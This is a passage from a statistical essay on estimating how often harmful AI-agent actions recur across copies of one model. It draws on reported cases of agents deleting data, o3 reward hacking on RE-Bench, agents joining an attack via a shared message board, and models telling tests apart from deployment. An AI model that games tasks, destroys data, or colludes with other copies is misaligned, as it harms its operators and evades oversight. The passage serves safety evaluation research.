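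The correlation also depends on which contexts the sample includes. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) recorded 18,240 runs on four scientific tasks, varying the agent's information, reasoning, time limit, underlying model and instructions to check its work. Among genuine attempts, about 54% of the variance in scores was between repeated runs of the same configuration. This share is larger than in most of the GAIA and FRAMES results, but the comparison is loose because Wiedmann and colleagues compared agent configurations, while Mustahsan and colleagues compared questions.

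Copies that do the same task may also receive differently worded prompts. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) changed benchmark questions without changing their meaning, for example by adding typos or extra spaces. These changes accounted for up to half of the variance in whether a model answered correctly. That is an upper bound, because the researchers ran each version only once and could not separate the effect of wording from random variation.

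An analyst should decide whether "the same context" means identical text or the same task in different words. Suppose a task always leads to harm with one wording and never with another, and both are equally common. If one copy causes harm, a second copy given the same wording will always cause it too, but a second copy given a randomly chosen wording will do so only half the time. To estimate recurrence across wordings, the analyst draws a new wording for each run of a task and applies the same estimator to that task's runs.

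### Applying the estimator to published counts of harm

Some recent studies report enough detail to estimate how often harmful actions themselves recur. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) built 108 offline simulations of 96 reported incidents with AI agents. A program checked the final state of each simulation to determine whether the agent had caused the reported harm.

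The paper lists results from three runs of each of ten scenarios with destructive actions. In the paper's own harness, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did harm in all three runs of a scenario where the agent copies cloud files that are only empty placeholders and then deletes the originals. It also did harm in one of three runs of a scenario where an agent deletes a production database during a ban on changes, and in no runs of the other eight. Given that one run of a scenario did harm, the estimated chance that another run of the same scenario also did harm is (3 × 2 + 1 × 0) / (2 × 4) = 0.75.

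The 95% interval around this estimate runs from 0 to 1, so it is useless. When the analyst resamples the ten scenarios, the placeholder scenario is the only harmful one in 24% of the samples, which give a recurrence of 1. The database scenario is the only harmful one in another 24%, which give 0, and 11% include neither. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran in the commercial product Claude Code, only the placeholder scenario led to harm, and it did so in all three runs. The estimate is then 1, but it comes from a single scenario.

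Two other sources have more runs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, looked for cheating by OpenAI's o3 model on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). It inspected runs with unusually high scores, so it may have missed cheating that did not produce such a score. It found cheating in 6 of 24 runs on one task, 12 of 28 on another and 21 of 21 on a third, but in none of the remaining 55 runs.

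*A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) lists how often three trained versions of the model Mistral-Large authorised a harmful action in ten scenarios, with 240 runs of each. The scenarios include a contaminated product lot and postponing a recall. A language model judged the runs.

| Agent | Data | Harm rate | Estimated recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, researchers' harness | 10 scenarios, 3 runs each | 13% | 75% |
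| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 10 scenarios, 3 runs each | 10% | 100% |
| o3, cheating on RE-Bench | 128 runs, cheating on 3 tasks | 30% | 70% |
| Mistral-Large, "Helpful" version | 10 scenarios, 240 runs each | 78% | 81% |
| Mistral-Large, "VA" version | 10 scenarios, 240 runs each | 63% | 68% |
| Mistral-Large, "SA" version | 10 scenarios, 240 runs each | 83% | 87% |

For o3, recurrence is more than twice the rate of cheating because the cheating was concentrated in three tasks. Without the task on which it always cheated, the recurrence estimate would fall from 70% to 34%. For Mistral-Large, recurrence is only three to five percentage points above the harm rate, and r is between about 0.12 and 0.23. Every version did harm in more than a third of the runs of every scenario, so one more harmful run provides little information about the scenario.

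*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) comes close to measuring recurrence directly. It describes 152 cases in which a reworded instruction had led Claude 4.5 Haiku to do something harmful while operating a computer. When the researchers ran each case five more times, 57.6% of the runs were harmful, and 87.5% of the cases produced harm at least once. If every case had the same 57.6% chance of harm, about 99% of them would have produced harm at least once, so the chance must differ between cases. The 19 cases in which harm never recurred may include rare accidents or errors by the model that judged the runs. The researchers had searched for instructions that cause harm, and all the cases came from eight tasks, so the 57.6% rate may not apply to ordinary use.

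Further tests by Wang and colleagues suggest that harm is concentrated in particular contexts. They ran 15 of their simulations another 30 times each with GPT-5.6 Luna. Harm recurred in every simulation that had led to harm in the main runs and never occurred in the others. Across all their simulations and five models, differences between simulations explained 75% of the variance in harm rates, while differences between models explained 2%. The 75% describes harm rates averaged over runs, so it is not an intraclass correlation, but it also suggests that harm depends heavily on context.

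They also went back to the first harmful step in 208 harmful runs and had the same model redo it five times, with everything before it unchanged. They classed only 14 of the 208 as rare slips, meaning the model repeated the harm in at most two of the five attempts and in none of three more. This is strong evidence that a copy with the same history will often make the same harmful choice. A copy that starts the task from the beginning may never reach that point, so its chance of doing the same harm can be much lower.

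These estimates come from known incidents that researchers rebuilt, tempting scenarios they wrote and searches for failures, not from random samples of an agent's ordinary work. The results make it reasonable to expect a harmful action to recur in the same context far more often than a low overall harm rate would suggest, but a company couldn't use the numbers for its own agents.

### When copies influence each other

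The formula assumes that copies in the same context sample independently. That assumption fails if the copies communicate or share a memory, because one copy's action can become part of another's context. Suppose the even model's copies write notes to a shared memory, and any copy that reads about a deletion has a 50% chance of imitating it. Tests of isolated copies would give a rate of only 1%, far below the rate among copies that read the note.

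Agents may start communicating without being told to. Wang and colleagues ran 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents on an isolated network and gave half of them a task they could not finish alone. A configuration file listed a message board, but nobody had told the agents to use it. Of the 35 stuck agents, 11 posted requests for help and all 35 read other agents' posts. When the file listed a read-only server instead, none of the 70 agents posted, although the board was still running.

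In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 of these agents on a shared message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack, including over 90% of the 533 that were active while it was spreading.

Dependence can also lower the number of harmful runs. If copies share one database, once one copy deletes a table, the others can't delete it. Zhou and colleagues warn that a provider's cache can also make test runs dependent on each other. If the cache returned a stored answer to every repeated request, the runs in each context would be all harmful or all harmless, and the estimated recurrence would be 100% for any model that did any harm.

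For copies that communicate, the analyst should test whole groups under the conditions of real use and record how many copies in each group do harm. Comparing the results with those of isolated copies in the same contexts shows how much harm communication adds. Each group counts as one observation, however many copies it contains. If 20 groups of 1,000 copies all finish without harm, the 3/n upper bound on the share of groups with harm is still 15%.

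## Testing whether a diversity score predicts shared failures

When harm is rare, measuring directly how often a model's failures recur takes many runs. Scoring the variety of the model's ordinary outputs and using the score to forecast recurrence would take far fewer.

A claim that a diversity score predicts shared failures needs its own evidence. Yagubyan found a correlation of 0.32 between sequence similarity and success, but measured both on the same runs of the same tasks. A stronger test would measure diversity on one set of tasks and failures on another. No published study appears to have done this for harmful actions by copies of one model. The closest test compares different models and counts wrong answers, and its results depend on what one expects unrelated models to have in common.

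### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On HELM, with 71 models, the average was 60%, compared with a third if models picked at random among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 12.7% for random picks.

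Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. Pairs of accurate models also agreed more, even after controlling for company and architecture. Buying models from two leading developers may therefore give less protection against shared errors than a customer expects.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, with up to 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Random ranking is a weak comparison, though, because some applicants don't suit the job, and careful human recruiters at different firms would also turn down many of the same people.

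### Agreement that comes from the questions

Difficult questions can make unrelated models fail together. Suppose a test has 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones. Two models answer independently, each with a 90% chance of getting an easy question right and a 10% chance of getting a hard one right. Each model therefore scores 50% on average. The models are both right or both wrong on an average of 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the questions, while someone who knew only their scores would expect 50%.

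Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much this matters on the same two leaderboards. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, to predict each result:

P(model j is right on item i) = Φ(a(i) × θ(j) + d(i))

Here θ(j) is the model's ability, d(i) is higher for easier items, a(i) measures how strongly ability affects the result, and Φ converts the total into a probability. The researchers subtracted the predictions from the actual results and measured how strongly the remainders correlated between models. When they gave all items the same difficulty, the correlations were mostly positive, as in earlier research. When they let difficulty vary, the correlations shrank substantially, and some became slightly negative.

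This correction can also hide real similarities. It infers difficulty from the models' answers, so when every model makes the same mistake, the question looks hard. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, the remaining correlations were little more than noise, but clear correlations appeared as they added models from other developers. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible null can explain any pattern of agreement. They advise justifying the choice of null and models, and checking whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable nulls.

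For a company that runs copies of one model, the raw recurrence probability is a better forecast of what the copies will do than excess agreement, because it includes the failures caused by difficult questions. If one copy in the example gets a question wrong, a second copy will get it wrong 82% of the time, and the company suffers both errors whatever caused them. If the null gives every context its own failure probability, isolated copies will show no excess agreement, even for the all-or-nothing model, whose copies always fail together. Excess agreement helps the company decide whether a different model would make a better backup.

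Raw correlations between errors can also mislead when models forecast events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared three older models on 568 yes-or-no questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. An error here is the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0). Every model's error includes the same outcome, which can make the errors correlate even when the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose half of the events happen, and two forecasters each forecast 50% plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86, although neither knows anything about the events. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but these come from earlier research on other questions.

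### Comparing models by compressing their answers

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested whether differences between models' open-ended answers predict shared errors on other tasks. For each of 100 requests from Infinity-Chat, the collection introduced in *Artificial Hivemind*, they sampled 50 answers from each of 38 models, which form 703 pairs.

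Their main measure is based on normalised compression distance (NCD). A compression program shortens a text by exploiting patterns in it. If two texts share patterns, the program can compress them together into less space than they need separately. For texts x and y,

NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

where C is the compressed size and xy is the two texts joined together. Suppose x compresses to 100 bytes, y to 120 bytes and the joined text to 150 bytes. The distance is (150 − 100) / 120 = 0.42. If the texts shared no patterns, the joined text would need 220 bytes and the distance would be 1.

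The distance also depends on how often each character occurs, regardless of order. To correct for this, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of every answer 20 times, which preserves the frequencies but destroys the order, and recalculated the distances. For each request, they fitted a line that predicts the real distances from the shuffled ones. A pair's score is its real distance minus the predicted distance, averaged over the requests. Two pairs of models had almost equal raw distances, 0.675 and 0.678, but scores of −0.047 and +0.013. The first pair's answers are more alike in their order than their character frequencies would suggest.

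Tieman and Markou call this score inferred generative-process diversity, because they intend it to reflect differences in how models produce text. It can't identify those processes, and it can be affected by prompts or sampling settings as well as by the models' weights. They compared it with semantic distance, the average cosine distance between two models' answers to the same request.

### Measuring shared wrong answers

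The failures came from ten separate benchmarks, including GSM8K and the expert-level tests GPQA-Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. Each model answered each question five times, which gives 25 pairings of answers for every two models. Tieman and Markou counted

agreement = (pairings with the same wrong answer) / (pairings with at least one wrong answer)

Suppose the right answer is A, one model answers B, B, B, C, A, and the other answers B, B, A, A, C. Pairing each answer from one model with each answer from the other gives 25 pairings. Six match on B and one matches on C. Excluding the two pairings in which both answers are right leaves 23, so the agreement is 7/23 = 0.304.

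Some of this agreement would occur by chance. The two models are wrong 80% and 60% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.48/0.92 = 52% of the pairings that contain an error. To estimate how often two wrong answers match, Tieman and Markou used the other 36 models, since a tempting wrong option attracts many models. If those models' wrong answers match half the time, the expected agreement is 0.261. The corrected score is then

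(observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.304 − 0.261) / (1 − 0.261) = 0.06

The researchers pool the counts over all questions in a benchmark before making this correction. Their baseline accounts for tempting wrong options but only partly for difficulty, because it uses each model's overall error rate. In the test with 50 easy and 50 hard questions, the baseline predicts that both models will be wrong in 33% of the cases where at least one is wrong, but the true figure is 69%. A corrected score above zero is therefore weak evidence that two models are alike. Comparisons between pairs of models are safer, because all pairs answer nearly the same questions.

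### What the scores predicted

The table shows the average correlations with shared wrong answers across the ten benchmarks. These are partial rank correlations, which means the researchers ranked the pairs of models on each measure and removed whatever the control variables could explain. They controlled for capability using the two models' average accuracy and the difference between their accuracies. A negative value means that more distant models share fewer wrong answers.

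| Measure | Capability controlled (95% interval) | Capability and the other measure controlled (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic distance | −0.019 (−0.108 to 0.070) | +0.160 (0.074 to 0.246) |
| Compression score | −0.148 (−0.245 to −0.050) | −0.216 (−0.309 to −0.122) |

When only capability was controlled for, semantic distance had no clear link to shared errors, while the compression score had a modest one. Squaring the compression score's correlations, −0.148 and −0.216, shows that it accounts for only about 2% to 5% of the remaining variation in the rankings. That may help when choosing among many models, but it is too little to reliably predict shared errors for a particular pair.

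With both controls, the compression score was negatively associated with shared errors on all ten benchmarks, although the interval excluded zero on only four. Shared errors fell from 0.167 among the pairs with the lowest compression scores to 0.086 among those with the highest. For semantic distance, the corresponding values were 0.141 and 0.139.

The result depends heavily on how the researchers processed the data and controlled for capability. Before they corrected for character frequencies, greater compression distance was associated with more shared errors (+0.101). The association was −0.143 in a sensitivity check that controlled for capability using ranked accuracies, but only −0.026 with raw accuracies. Tieman and Markou argue that ranks fit the data better, which is reasonable, but a test on new models would be more convincing.

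The intervals in the table describe variation between ten benchmarks, all run on the same 38 models, so they may understate the uncertainty about other models. Tieman and Markou tested the link to errors with only one compression program, and they did not test whether a team of more distant models performs better.

### Why semantic distance changes sign

Semantic distance and the compression score overlap strongly, with a rank correlation of 0.789. Controlling for the compression score removes about 62% of the variation in semantic distance, and the value of +0.160 describes only the remainder. It therefore may not mean that models whose outputs vary more in meaning share more errors.

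The sign change follows almost entirely from the overlap. Let s be semantic distance, c the compression score and f shared failures. The formula for a partial correlation is

r(s, f given c) = (r(s,f) − r(s,c) × r(c,f)) / √((1 − r(s,c)²) × (1 − r(c,f)²))

The numerator is −0.019 + 0.789 × 0.148 = 0.098, and the denominator is 0.608, so the result is about +0.16. It is approximate because the 0.789 does not control for capability. A measure with almost no link to failure gets a positive value because it overlaps with a measure that has a negative link.

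An analyst who chooses models for their semantic distance usually won't hold the compression score fixed. Models that differ more in meaning also tend to differ more in compression, and the two scores' associations with shared errors roughly cancel. The relevant value for that analyst is therefore −0.019, which gives no good reason to expect more or fewer shared errors.

### From different models to copies of one model

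These results are about wrong answers from different models, so they may not apply to harmful actions by copies of the same model. Two copies with the same settings produce text by the same process, so any distance between the models is zero. We also can't infer much from a wrong multiple-choice answer about whether an agent will delete a table.

An appendix by Tieman and Markou comes closer to the case of copies by comparing repeated answers from the same model to the same request. Models' average semantic distance ranged from 0.134 to 0.273, and their average raw compression distance ranged from 0.483 to 0.719. The two measures ranked the models similarly (a correlation of 0.875), so some models are more varied than others on both. But Tieman and Markou did not test whether the more varied models repeat their errors less often.

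Their data could support a first test because each model answered every benchmark question five times. An analyst could apply the recurrence estimator to each model's wrong answers and compare the result with how varied its responses to the open-ended requests were. But with only 38 models, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.32 to be distinguished from zero, so the test would probably miss an association as weak as the ones in the table.

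A single score for a whole model also misses differences between contexts. In the incident simulations by Wang and colleagues, harm rates depended far more on the simulation than on the model, so even a perfect ranking of the five models would be little help in identifying which contexts are dangerous. A useful score would probably have to vary with the context.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) is a theoretical study of several predictors trained on the same data. If the data lack examples of some group, all the predictors may fail on that group, and retraining with new random choices won't help much. Retraining helps when those random choices caused the failures. Copies of a language model share both their training data and the random choices made in training, so only sampling and differences in context can make them behave differently. A flaw in their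 weights could produce the same harmful decision every time, even if the copies word their replies very differently.

### Low variety can accompany safety or harm

It is also unclear in advance whether more variety should mean more harm or less. *Safety Instincts* (2025) examined jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and reports that refusals had lower token entropy than harmful answers across four models and 1,000 attempts. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) reports the opposite association in systems that use extra computation to answer. Attacks on four models succeeded more often when entropy was lower, with correlations between −0.61 and −0.84. Both findings can be right, because the first compares kinds of answer and the second relates entropy to how often attacks succeed.

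The direction can depend on the mix of contexts. Suppose, for example, that an agent works in 125 contexts, with one copy running in each.

| Chance of harm per run | Contexts | Entropy of harm (bits) | Harmful first runs expected | Chance that a second copy repeats the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 0.29 | 5 | 5% |
| 50% | 20 | 1 | 10 | 50% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.29 | 4.75 | 95% |

Together, the low-entropy contexts (those with a 5% or 95% chance of harm) have a recurrence probability of 49%, almost the same as the 50% in the high-entropy contexts, so knowing the entropy barely improves the forecast. If there were ten contexts with a 95% chance of harm instead of five, recurrence in the low-entropy contexts would be 64%. With only two, it would be 30%. Low entropy would predict more recurrence in the first case and less in the second, so a rule learned from one mix of contexts could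 be wrong in another.

### A test on held-out contexts

The missing test would use one model with the settings that a company plans to deploy. If the scores came only from a separate set of contexts, the model would supply a single value of each score, and the analyst would need dozens of models to look for a relationship. To learn about one model, the analyst can instead score each context separately and check whether a rule learned on some contexts works on others:

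1. Define harm, then sort the contexts into families, such as deleting data, sending messages and making payments. Put whole families into either a development set or a held-out set, so that near-copies of a task don't appear in both.
2. Run each context 20 times from the same starting state. Use ten runs to calculate the scores and the other ten to measure recurrence. Otherwise, the same chance event could affect both.
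3. Calculate a score of each kind from the scoring runs. The set could include 1 − Self-BLEU for wording, semantic entropy for meaning, mean pairwise distance for embeddings and the effective number of action labels for actions.
4. On the development set, fit a separate rule that turns each score into a forecast of recurrence. Fix the rules before looking at any results from the held-out set.
5. For every harmful outcome run in the held-out set, compare each forecast with the other nine outcome runs in that context.

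The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, is a suitable way to compare the forecasts. Lower is better. Suppose the overall harm rate is 1%, but when one copy causes harm, a second copy repeats it in 60% of cases, and one diversity score divides those cases into two equal groups with recurrence probabilities of 90% and 30%.

| Forecast of recurrence | Brier score |
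|---|---|
| Overall harm rate (1%) for every context | 0.588 |
| Average recurrence (60%) for every context | 0.240 |
| 90% or 30%, depending on the diversity score | 0.150 |

A forecast that uses only the harm rate is easy to beat, because it ignores the fact that one copy has already done harm. The average recurrence from the development set is a fairer baseline, so the diversity score's contribution is the drop from 0.240 to 0.150. If the company can label the ten scoring runs, it should also try a forecast based on how many of them were harmful, and add a diversity score only if it improves on that forecast. The action score needs particular care, because labels such as "deleted the live table" already contain most of the information about harm.

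The simulations by Wang and colleagues are a good starting point because 106 of the 108 have at least one control. A matched control keeps the task but removes the hazard blamed for the incident. The five models did harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of control runs. If a diversity score is the same with and without the hazard, it probably reflects the task more than the hazard.

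However, 108 simulations are too few. At those harm rates, only about 19 to 36 of them would have a harmful first run. With 36 such contexts, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.33 to be distinguishable from zero, while 200 would lower that threshold to 0.14. Finding 200 of them would take about 800 simulations if a quarter of first runs were harmful. Wang and colleagues spent an average of $3.28 to build each simulation, so money may not be the main obstacle. But they could verify only 244 incidents, so the test would also need many invented contexts or ordinary tasks.

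Results from simulations may not carry over to real use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real deployment, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Deployment logs would help, but they seldom contain several runs from the same context. A company could save the full context whenever a deployed copy does harm, replay it several times in an isolated environment and compare how often the harm recurs with the forecast. Some of the replays should omit signs of a test, because a model that notices them may behave differently.
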